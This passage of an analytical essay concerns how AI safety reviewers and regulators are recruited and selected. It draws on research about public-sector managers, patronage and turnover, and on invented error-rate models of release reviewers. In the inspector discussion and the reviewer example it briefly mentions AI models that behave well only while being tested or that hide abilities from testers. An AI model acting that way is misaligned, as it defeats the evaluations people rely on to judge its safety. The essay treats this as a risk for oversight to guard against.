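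Employers could also recruit 100 experienced outsiders each year. If 60% stay and half of those are ready after two years, each intake yields 30 people. The first 30 would be ready at the end of year three, and eight intakes would have yielded 240 by the end of year ten.

| Plan | Ready from each intake | Intakes ready by end of year ten | Total ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 newcomers a year | 60 | 2 | 120 |
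| 1,000 newcomers a year | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| 500 newcomers a year, ready after five years instead of eight | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| 100 experienced outsiders a year | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| 500 newcomers and 100 outsiders a year | 60 and 30 | 2 and 8 | 360 |

On these assumptions, recruiting 100 outsiders a year adds 240 senior people over the decade, twice as many as recruiting 500 extra newcomers a year. The newcomers add more in the long run, because each year's intake eventually yields twice as many senior people as a year's intake of outsiders. The newcomers' total catches up at the end of year 14.

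Getting people ready in five years instead of eight would help more than doubling the intake. Employers could try this by letting junior staff make smaller decisions early, such as approving low-risk systems while a senior colleague reviews a sample. Doubling the intake would also require many more supervisors. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, 1,000 newcomers a year in three intakes would need about 280 mentors at a time, or a quarter of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count.

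The 60% is similar to GovAI's figure for one year, so it is optimistic for eight years. There is no good evidence for the 20%, or for how quickly outsiders learn. But newcomers would face a long delay under any plausible numbers. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, even outsiders recruited now would arrive too late for some of the most important decisions.

### Experienced people from other fields

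People who have licensed nuclear plants, investigated air accidents or approved medicines already have much of what a decision-maker needs. Unlike many AI researchers, they have had to act on incomplete evidence while a company lost money waiting, and to answer for the result.

Inspectors from other industries would still have to learn how AI models work, and some of their experience could mislead them. An aviation inspector is used to wings that bend the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A former aviation inspector could probably learn to judge a hospital's procedure for approving AI systems within a few months. To judge whether a frontier model had hidden its abilities from testers, the inspector would need much longer or the help of a good technical adviser.

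The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, health care, government and technology. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three organisations said they struggled to interpret qualifications from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates knew the AI safety community, for example by asking which events they had attended. In a comment on the article, a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience said that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. Employers who believe this will reject people with the government experience that Teichman's interviewees wanted.

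Selection formulas can have a similar effect. In summer 2026, MATS ranked applicants to its main technical track with this composite:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

It multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience closely matched the projects on offer, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who earned 90 on every part of the application would score 90 overall if their experience was a close match, but only 72 if it was distant. This makes sense for choosing researchers who have ten weeks to produce results. An agency looking for future decision-makers should not copy it, because it would lower the scores of nuclear inspectors and air accident investigators.

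Employers have good reasons to be cautious. A bad senior appointment can do a lot of damage in a small organisation, and a newcomer to the field needs supervision even at 50. Leaving a post empty also has drawbacks, though some organisations said in the interviews that they preferred a vacancy to a risky appointment.

One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single test of writing, analysis and communication, and those who passed could apply to every federal agency for a two-year paid post. AI safety has no single employer like the federal government, but several organisations could still share an assessment. Each organisation would then not have to read hundreds of applications, and experienced applicants would not have to start again with every employer.

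Programmes for experienced people have begun to appear. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has a senior track in its fellowship, but one participant listed in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* already works on national security at AISI, so taking part may improve that person's work but does not add anyone to government. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a Washington programme for technical people moving into policy and M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals. It is too early to know how many participants in these programmes will get senior posts.

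### Secondments from AI companies

Some knowledge exists only inside the leading companies. Teichman's interviewees explained that safety staff there have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at programming, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can study this work properly from outside, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. In June, Anthropic and the White House argued about whether a safeguard could be fixed in a week. A government that wants to answer such a question would benefit from having someone who has done this kind of work.

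In a secondment, a company lends an employee to a government body for a fixed period and usually takes them back afterwards. If six companies each lent five people for a year at a time, governments would have 30 experienced specialists almost immediately. They would still have only 30 in year ten, unless some chose to stay. If one in five stayed, governments would gain six permanent staff a year, or 60 over the decade. Judging by this example, whose numbers are also invented, persuading people to stay seems to matter more than the size of the scheme.

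Secondees have the same conflict of interest as outside auditors with ties to the companies, and it is worse if they expect to return to their old jobs. A secondee from OpenAI could reasonably help CAISI design a hacking test or explain how classifiers work, but should not judge OpenAI's models or help decide whether Anthropic may release one. Secondments would therefore give governments knowledge but few additional decision-makers.

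Non-profits can lend people with fewer commercial conflicts. GovAI has sent researchers to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These researchers know policy well, but most have not worked on safeguards inside a frontier company. Experts can also spend time inside companies. Anthropic now offers established technical leaders paid research placements of six weeks to six months, according to cleverhack's list. If regulators could send staff on similar placements, they would learn how a company works without hiring from it, though the staff might come back hoping for a job there.

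### AI systems that take over part of the work

AI already does a good deal of skilled research work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

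How much expert time this saves depends on how long it takes to check the results. Say an expert has 20 tasks of three hours each, or 60 hours of work, and the agents get 46% of them right. The expert checks every result and redoes the failures:

- if a check takes half an hour: 10 hours of checking + 32.4 hours of redoing = 42.4 hours
- if a check takes two hours: 40 hours of checking + 32.4 hours of redoing = 72.4 hours.

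AI saves almost a third of the expert's time in the first case, but in the second the expert would have been faster working alone. AI saves time only if a check takes less than about 83 minutes. These figures also hold only if the expert notices every failure, which is optimistic for safety work.

Senior people seem to benefit most. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers spot and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build programs that someone later has to rewrite. This is good evidence that AI can help scarce experts get more done, at least in software. AI can also be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $528,000 over 220 working days. CAISI's 2026 budget could pay for 43 people. If they all used AI that heavily, it would cost about $23 million, more than the whole budget, though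 most officials would need far less.

AI also creates more decisions for experts to make. US federal agencies' uses of AI have grown fivefold, so even if AI halved the time each review takes, reviewers would have two and a half times as much work as before. Recruitment has the same problem on a smaller scale. Applicants use AI to write CVs that match a job description suspiciously well, so employers need more time to find out who can do the job. MATS has responded by having AI screen and score applications before its mentors see them, but Zurek reports that most people who run such programmes distrust AI reviews of CVs.

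The loss of junior jobs would be a slower effect but could be more serious. Organisations told Teichman that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Juniors learn judgement partly by doing this work and being corrected, as security beginners do when they check alerts. In the example of 500 newcomers a year, suppose that fewer junior jobs cut the share who become ready for senior posts from 20% to 10%. Each intake would then yield 30 people instead of 60, and only 60 would be ready by the end of year ten. Employers would notice the shortfall late, because AI would meanwhile be making their senior staff more productive. AI tutors and simulated exercises might replace some of the lost practice, but employers would have to organise them.

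Experts may also approve AI advice without properly checking it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which they had deliberately made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%.

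*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review that combined the results of 106 experiments, found a similar problem. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. People who were better than the AI at a task tended to benefit from its help. The experiments used older systems, so they are weak evidence of how accurate today's AI advice is. But when an AI system becomes better than its reviewer at most of a task, the reviewer may find it harder to know when to overrule it.

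AI is therefore more promising for preparing evidence than for approving decisions. It can run extra tests, search long logs and draft a risk assessment for an expert to challenge. Experts could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and employers could plant known errors to measure how many reviewers catch. Both measures would use some of the time that AI saves.

Even a very accurate AI system would supply only part of what makes a decision-maker qualified. It can provide knowledge, but it cannot face an inquest or lose its job over a bad decision. Its independence is also doubtful if one of the companies under review built it. If a government tester relies on an Anthropic model to assess Anthropic's next one, the assessment could be biased, and switching to a model from OpenAI, a competitor, would only partly solve that problem.

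## What research shows about the effects of poor appointments

Nobody appears to have measured how much harm poorly chosen decision-makers do in AI. Companies and governments keep most of the evidence behind critical decisions private, and the disasters that good reviewers prevent can't be counted. But economists and political scientists have studied appointments in welfare offices, schools, hospitals, colonies and warships, often by comparing different people in the same job. In most of these settings, who held the job made a measurable difference. Officials with political or family ties often did worse, though in the Royal Navy they did much better.

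### How much one manager matters

Italy's social security agency processes claims for pensions, unemployment benefits and disability insurance in local offices that all follow the same rules. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied how much the manager of an office affects its output. The data cover 494 offices between 2011 and 2017. Each type of claim has a weight that reflects how long it should take, and an office's monthly productivity is

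weighted claims processed in a quarter ÷ (full-time staff × 3).

An anti-corruption law requires managers in the main offices to move every five years, and some managers in smaller branches move too. Fenizia could therefore observe the same office under different managers, and the same manager in different offices. A manager one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five in six managers) raised an office's productivity by 10%, with no loss of quality.

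These managers could not fire anyone and could rarely hire. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a better manager arrived, perhaps because the manager gave the more prestigious tasks to more productive colleagues. But differences between managers explained only 9% of the variation in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices. A good new director may therefore struggle to fix a badly organised agency.

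Individuals seem to matter more in Russian public procurement. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) analysed 16 million purchases. They used the contract text to sort purchases into narrow categories and compared what different officials paid for nearly identical goods. Because many officials had bought for several organisations, and many organisations had used several officials, the researchers could separate the effects of the two. Together, officials and organisations accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with each contributing about half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had done as well as those at the 75th percentile, the state would have saved about 12%, or $10 billion a year.

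Best and colleagues also found that the effect of a rule depended on which officials applied it. To help domestic manufacturers, Russia paid winning suppliers of foreign products only 85% of their bid for some goods. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied this rule, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did, and for some of the best officials they rose. The researchers attribute this to weak officials having attracted few bidders, so that a rule that drew in local firms helped them a lot, while good officials already had plenty of competition. This is a reason to doubt that a safety framework copied from one AI company to another will produce the same decisions. For example, a strict checklist might greatly improve a weak safety team but hinder a strong one.

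The evidence from hospitals conflicts. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, Propper, Janke and Sadun, 2019) found that chief executives of large English public hospitals could not systematically improve an index combining many aspects of performance. However, *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that hospital deaths in Chile fell by 8% after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for hospital chiefs. A change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. People who had studied management replaced doctors with no management training, and the improvement came from the hospitals that recruited better chiefs.

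The two results are compatible if the English hospitals already chose chiefs of similar quality, or if the combined index hid improvements in particular areas. The Chilean study is more useful for AI because it measured how a better selection process affected deaths. It doesn't show that technical specialists make the best leaders, since many of the people who lost their posts were doctors who had never learned to run a hospital.

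### Political appointees and staff turnover

American presidents appoint the heads of many federal bureaus, while career civil servants run others. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the two groups using scores that the Bush administration gave to 614 federal programmes. Officials scored each programme out of 100 by answering 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions, and half of the score depended on results.

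Programmes under political appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those under career managers, after Lewis allowed for differences in their type, size and political origins. That is a modest gap, enough to move a programme from the 95th percentile to the 90th. Two things that career managers had more of went with higher scores:

- A chief who had worked in the bureau before scored 4 to 5 points higher. This was true of 71% of career managers but only 25% of appointees who needed Senate approval.
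- Ten more months in the post added 2 to 2.5 points, though the benefit ran out after about seven to ten years. Career managers had been in their posts for 38 months on average, and Senate-approved appointees for 20.

Appointees more often had higher degrees and experience managing businesses, but neither made a clear difference. On this evidence, having three heads in 2026 would have been a problem for CAISI even if each had been excellent. But promoting insiders would be harder at CAISI than in an old bureau, because it was founded in 2023 and has no long-serving staff.

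The White House budget office helped set the scores. If it was biased, it probably favoured the president's appointees, so the true gap may be larger. Appointees may also have had harder programmes to run, although Lewis looked for signs of this and found none. But when Lewis used the administration's five broad grades instead of the numerical scores, the difference between the two groups was no longer clear with the full set of controls.

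Some appointees also do worse than others. CSDI (2013), a policy brief from Vanderbilt University, describes later work by Gallo and Lewis, who found that patronage appointees scored lower than both other appointees and career managers, and that time in the post helped.

Personal ties can change how hard even an able official works. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied the governors of British colonies, whom a minister in London appointed at his own discretion until 1930. The minister changed about every three years, so the same governor might serve under a relative or someone from the same school, and later under a stranger. Xu collected records on 456 governors in 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966. Governors earned 10% more while connected to the minister, because they got better-paid colonies. But a connected governor raised 4% less revenue a year than the same governor in the same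 colony without a connection, partly by granting more tax exemptions.

London wanted revenue from its governors, but revenue is a poor measure of how well the people of a colony lived. Newspapers also reported more unrest under connected governors. The gaps in pay and revenue both disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. Because Xu compared each governor with himself, a lack of ability cannot explain the difference within a posting. Connected governors seem to have performed worse because they had less to fear from the minister. A safety official who owes the job to a friend in government, or to a company's chief executive, could become less strict for the same reason.

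Frequent changes of staff can do damage even without favouritism. In Brazil, a new mayor can replace many municipal employees, including headteachers. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared municipalities where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with those where it had narrowly lost. These municipalities should be similar in most other ways. Where the party changed, pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th.

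Schools that the municipality did not control showed no such fall, so general political upheaval is an unlikely cause. Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party sharply increased the replacement of headteachers and teachers in municipal schools. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, a companion paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco covering all municipal employees, found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, a replication by other researchers, supports the main result.

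The effect on each pupil was small, and a school can recover over several years, but an AI testing team has less time to recover. If the two people who understand how a company monitors its models leave in the same month, their replacements may have to judge the next model before they have learned how the monitoring works.

### When patronage works

The eighteenth-century Royal Navy relied on family connections and was the most successful navy in the world. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) examined whether it won despite patronage or partly because of it. They traced the careers of 5,848 officers between 1690 and 1849 and used family trees to identify those related, even distantly, to one of the navy's two top leaders. Those leaders changed with London politics, so an officer could gain or lose a connection without doing anything himself.

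The crucial promotion was to post-captain, which gave an officer command of a larger warship. Before it, officers with and without connections fought about equally well. Afterwards, those who had a connection when they were promoted achieved 0.126 more successes a year, such as capturing or sinking an enemy ship, than those who had not. This advantage was about 70% of the average of 0.177 successes a year.

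To rule out the possibility that admirals had given their relatives better ships, Voth and Xu looked at 172 duels between single ships that had met by chance. British ships won 67% of these duels on average, but captains with a family connection won 87%. Connected and unconnected captains each lost 9% of their duels. The difference was in duels that ended without a winner, which were 24% of the total for unconnected captains and only 3% for connected ones.

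Voth and Xu's explanation is that admirals knew things about their relatives that no service record contained, such as who would keep fighting when it got dangerous. Admirals could use this knowledge to promote their ablest relatives, or they could favour relatives regardless of ability, and they seem to have done more of the first. Losing a ship reduced a relative's chances of promotion more than a stranger's, which is hard to explain as favouritism. But some admirals promoted relatives with poor records, and those officers went on to perform badly. Promotion depended more on merit in wartime, when mistakes did the most harm.

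Family upbringing may account for part of the advantage. *Legacy on Deck*, a later paper by Voth and Xu, found that the sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died. If fathers taught their sons to fight, the navy could have found the same talent by testing everyone.

Private knowledge about candidates is probably valuable in AI too. Someone who has worked with a researcher for ten years knows whether that person admits to awkward results, which a CV will not reveal. An employer in a small field is likely to hire through such ties anyway. But a company that puts the chief executive's loyal friend in charge of safety may go years without evidence that the friend is bad at the job, whereas the navy could count captured ships and soon see which captains were good.

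Connections can also help after the appointment. *How patronage delivers* (Toral, 2024) studied Brazilian municipalities through two natural experiments, two surveys and interviews with the people involved. It argues that ties between officials and politicians can make officials more accountable and more effective. For instance, a headteacher who knows the mayor may get a broken roof repaired with one phone call, and a mayor who chose the headteacher can demand better results. In the interview *How can bureaucracies overcome political challenges?*, Toral said that researchers had underestimated these advantages.

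Toral found both helpful and harmful effects, so the findings are evidence that political appointments aren't always bad, but they don't support making more of them. They also fit the evidence on turnover from the same country. The headteacher's phone call works only while the mayor is in office, and a new mayor may replace the headteacher. Moving CAISI's senior officials closer to the White House could have the same benefit and weakness.

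Politicians may also choose better people when they expect somebody to check. *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection* (León and Santos, 2024) shows that random audits in Brazil improved the quality of public employees. Politicians made more effort to recruit well and relied less on patronage. Random checks also helped make Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. An AI agency could apply this cheaply by publishing how it chose each senior official and letting an independent body review a sample of the choices.

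### What pay changes

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested whether higher pay attracts people who care more about money than about public service. In their experiment, the Mexican government offered randomly chosen salaries for public posts. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people in 106 localities. Higher salaries drew applicants with higher IQs and more suitable personalities, who were no less inclined towards public work.

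Higher pay also led more people to accept the job. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 2, so a 10% higher salary would increase the number of people willing to take the post by about 20%. Higher pay was especially useful in poorer and more remote municipalities, which otherwise struggled to recruit.

The elasticity is unlikely to apply to an engineer who earns $500,000 at an AI company, since a government salary would still be less than half of that after a 10% increase. The finding about motivation is more likely to apply, because it is relevant to a general worry about paying officials well. But it concerns applicants, and an able applicant can still make poor decisions.

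Evidence from Italy is more relevant to senior AI officials. In 2014 the Italian government capped the highest public salaries. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that managers affected by the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to leave for the private sector. The most productive were especially likely to leave, and some of their best colleagues left too. The cap cut the cost of public employment by 0.1% and the productivity of public management by about 2%. The US government's pay limits could do similar harm at CAISI, whose best testers have much better offers elsewhere than most of the Italian managers had.

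### A reviewer with twenty releases a year

An invented example makes it easier to see what a weak appointment could cost. Suppose that a reviewer with power to block releases examines 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. A strong reviewer misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. A weak reviewer misses 40% and wrongly blocks 20%. Over ten years they see 10 dangerous models and 190 safe ones:

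- strong reviewer: 10 × 10% = 1 dangerous release, and 190 × 5% = 9.5 wrongful blocks
- weak reviewer: 10 × 40% = 4 dangerous releases, and 190 × 20% = 38 wrongful blocks.

The weak reviewer is worse for both safety and business. Colleagues will also have less reason to trust this reviewer's objections. Only six of the 44 models the weak reviewer blocks are dangerous, so an executive who overrules an objection will be right about six times in seven. By comparison, about half of the strong reviewer's blocks are correct.

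If a second reviewer of the same quality can also block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both reviewers miss it. Assuming they make their mistakes independently, the chance of that is 40% × 40% = 16% for two weak reviewers, or 1.6 dangerous releases in ten years. But a safe model now has to satisfy both reviewers, so the chance of a wrongful block rises to 1 − (80% × 80%) = 36%.

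Two reviewers with the same training may overlook the same things. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models behave well only while someone is testing them, and that neither weak reviewer ever notices this. To miss 40% overall, each must also miss one in seven of the remaining 70%. The chance that both miss a dangerous model is then

30% + 70% × (1/7 × 1/7) = about 31%.

| Reviewers | Dangerous releases in ten years | Safe models wrongly blocked |
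|---|---|---|
| One strong | 1 | 9.5 |
| One weak | 4 | 38 |
| Two strong, independent | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| Two weak, independent | 1.6 | 68.4 |
| Two weak, with a shared blind spot | 3.1 | 68.4 |

One strong reviewer does better than two independent weak ones on both safety and wrongful blocks. When two reviewers share a blind spot, the second opinion loses most of its safety benefit but still adds just as many wrongful blocks. A company should therefore choose a second reviewer who works differently from the first. Someone who has investigated air accidents might be more useful than another graduate of the same AI fellowship, even if the investigator knows less about models.

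The error rates are made up, and no study gives real ones for people who review AI models. The calculation also assumes that nobody overrules the reviewer, which is untrue at the leading companies.

### Decisions that are rare and fast

An Italian office processes claims every day, and a Russian official may make hundreds of purchases, so there is enough data to identify the poor performers. The reviewer in the example sees only one dangerous model a year. Over three years, a weak reviewer has a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of catching all three, and a strong one has a 73% chance. If the two types are equally common, almost a quarter of the reviewers who catch all three will be weak. A weak reviewer would block more than twice as many models in total as a strong one, but employers could easily mistake that for caution.

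Unlike the navy, employers therefore cannot rely on results to correct a poor appointment. They have to choose more carefully at the start and test reviewers on past cases with known answers. This makes the Chilean evidence on competitive recruitment more relevant to AI than the naval evidence on patronage.

The naval duels resemble a critical AI decision in some ways. A captain had to decide quickly, with incomplete information and no chance to consult London, and hundreds of people might die. But the quality admirals seem to have recognised in their relatives was an unwillingness to break off a fight, which could be dangerous in somebody deciding whether to release a model. Postponing a release is often sensible, and a good decision-maker has to be willing to stop when the evidence is unclear.

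Turnover probably does more harm when decisions must be made quickly. A new headteacher has a school year to learn the job, while Anthropic's executives had 90 minutes to respond to the White House in June. In an emergency, people depend on what they already know and whom they already trust. Lewis's finding that experience inside the bureau matters more than general management experience fits this, although he studied mostly routine programmes.

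It is much harder to infer anything about catastrophes. Both Fenizia and Best and colleagues measured average performance, and a manager who processes 10% more claims is not necessarily 10% less likely to overlook a disaster. Lewis began with Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after which newspapers and officials asked whether the many political appointees at the Federal Emergency Management Agency had contributed to its poor response. Lewis thinks his results support that concern, but we cannot tell from one hurricane how the agency would have done under career managers. There have not yet been enough AI disasters to make that kind of comparison either.

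### Elected officials or experts

Elected officials have a good claim to make critical decisions even if they cannot interpret a test report. Machine learning researchers have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software, because that is a question of values. Voters can also remove a president, which they cannot do to a researcher at CAISI. Presidents need appointees who will carry out their choices, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that most career executives would not relish doing so.

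Lewis found some support for this view. Bureau chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher on whether their programmes had a clear purpose and a sound design, but they were no better at managing the programmes or getting results. This suggests that people with political experience can help decide what a policy is for, but that someone else should often run it.

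The reviewer example shows how facts and values can be separated. Suppose an agency has two strong, independent reviewers. If either can block a release, the agency can expect 0.1 dangerous releases and 18.5 wrongful blocks in ten years. If both must object to block a release, it can expect 1.9 dangerous releases but only 0.5 wrongful blocks. Letting either reviewer block a release therefore prevents 1.8 dangerous releases but adds 18 wrongful blocks, or about ten for each dangerous release prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a dangerous release would be and how much people would lose from the delays. An elected official can legitimately choose either rule, but first needs to know the error rates, which only experts can estimate.

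Officials therefore need expert advice that they cannot easily ignore. A better procedure than the one Howard Lutnick used in June would have the experts write down their finding before the decision. The official could still overrule them, but would have to publish a signed statement of reasons, without any details that would help an attacker. In an emergency, the official could act first and publish the reasons within two weeks.

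This only works if experts can give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs. According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, President Trump's "Schedule F" order of October 2020 would have let agencies dismiss some civil servants without cause, opening their posts to politically motivated hiring and firing. Fixed terms would give experts more protection. In Lewis's data, programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, twice the gap between career managers and appointees. But only 7% of the observations involved fixed terms, and those bureaus may have been better for other reasons.

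Protecting experts also carries a risk because, as Lewis points out, a competent, permanent staff is harder for elected officials to control. AI experts come from a small number of companies and research groups, and they may all miss something a politician would notice, such as how a model will affect jobs in a particular town. That is a good reason to give elected officials the final say and to make any disagreement public.

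The democratic argument does not support Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, because no voter chose them. Company executives can defend their power over releases only by pointing to their expertise. But the governors who served under friends show that an able person can do worse when nobody above them is strict.
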